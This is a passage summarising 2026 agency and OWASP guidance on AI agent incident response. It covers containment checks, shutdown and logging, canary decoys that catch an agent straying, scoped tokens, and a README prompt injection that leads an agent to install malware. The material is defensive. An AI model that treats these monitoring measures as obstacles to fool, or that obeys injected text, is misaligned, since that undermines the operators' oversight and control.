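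NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The full title refers to "super intelligence", now the US government's term for AI.) The agencies want operators to verify containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this means checking that monitoring, logging, network allowlists and shutdown work. That is much like rerunning the acceptance test. The agencies also suggest planting canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. The dummy credential can serve as one if the operator leaves it in place and watches for its use.

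These practices don't cover every package incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. If a README tricks an agent into installing malware, the operator needs an ordinary security-incident plan. In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the agencies for leaving access tokens and agent identities out of the layers they want monitored. This is a good reason to keep the code host's own record of what the proxy's token did.

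NIST addressed agent identities separately in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its principles, which include temporary, revocable access and a record that the agent can't alter. The token limited to one repository and one branch fits these principles if it also expires when the task ends.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes three risks that bear directly on package access: abuse of identity and privileges, weaknesses in the supply chain, and unexpected code execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes unexpected code execution as running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. The list is useful for finding missing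 controls. For example, an operator who installs only approved packages has dealt with the supply chain risk, but leaving a cloud password in the sandbox still allows abuse of identity and privileges.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still examining how logging should change for AI systems and may update its log-management guide as a result.
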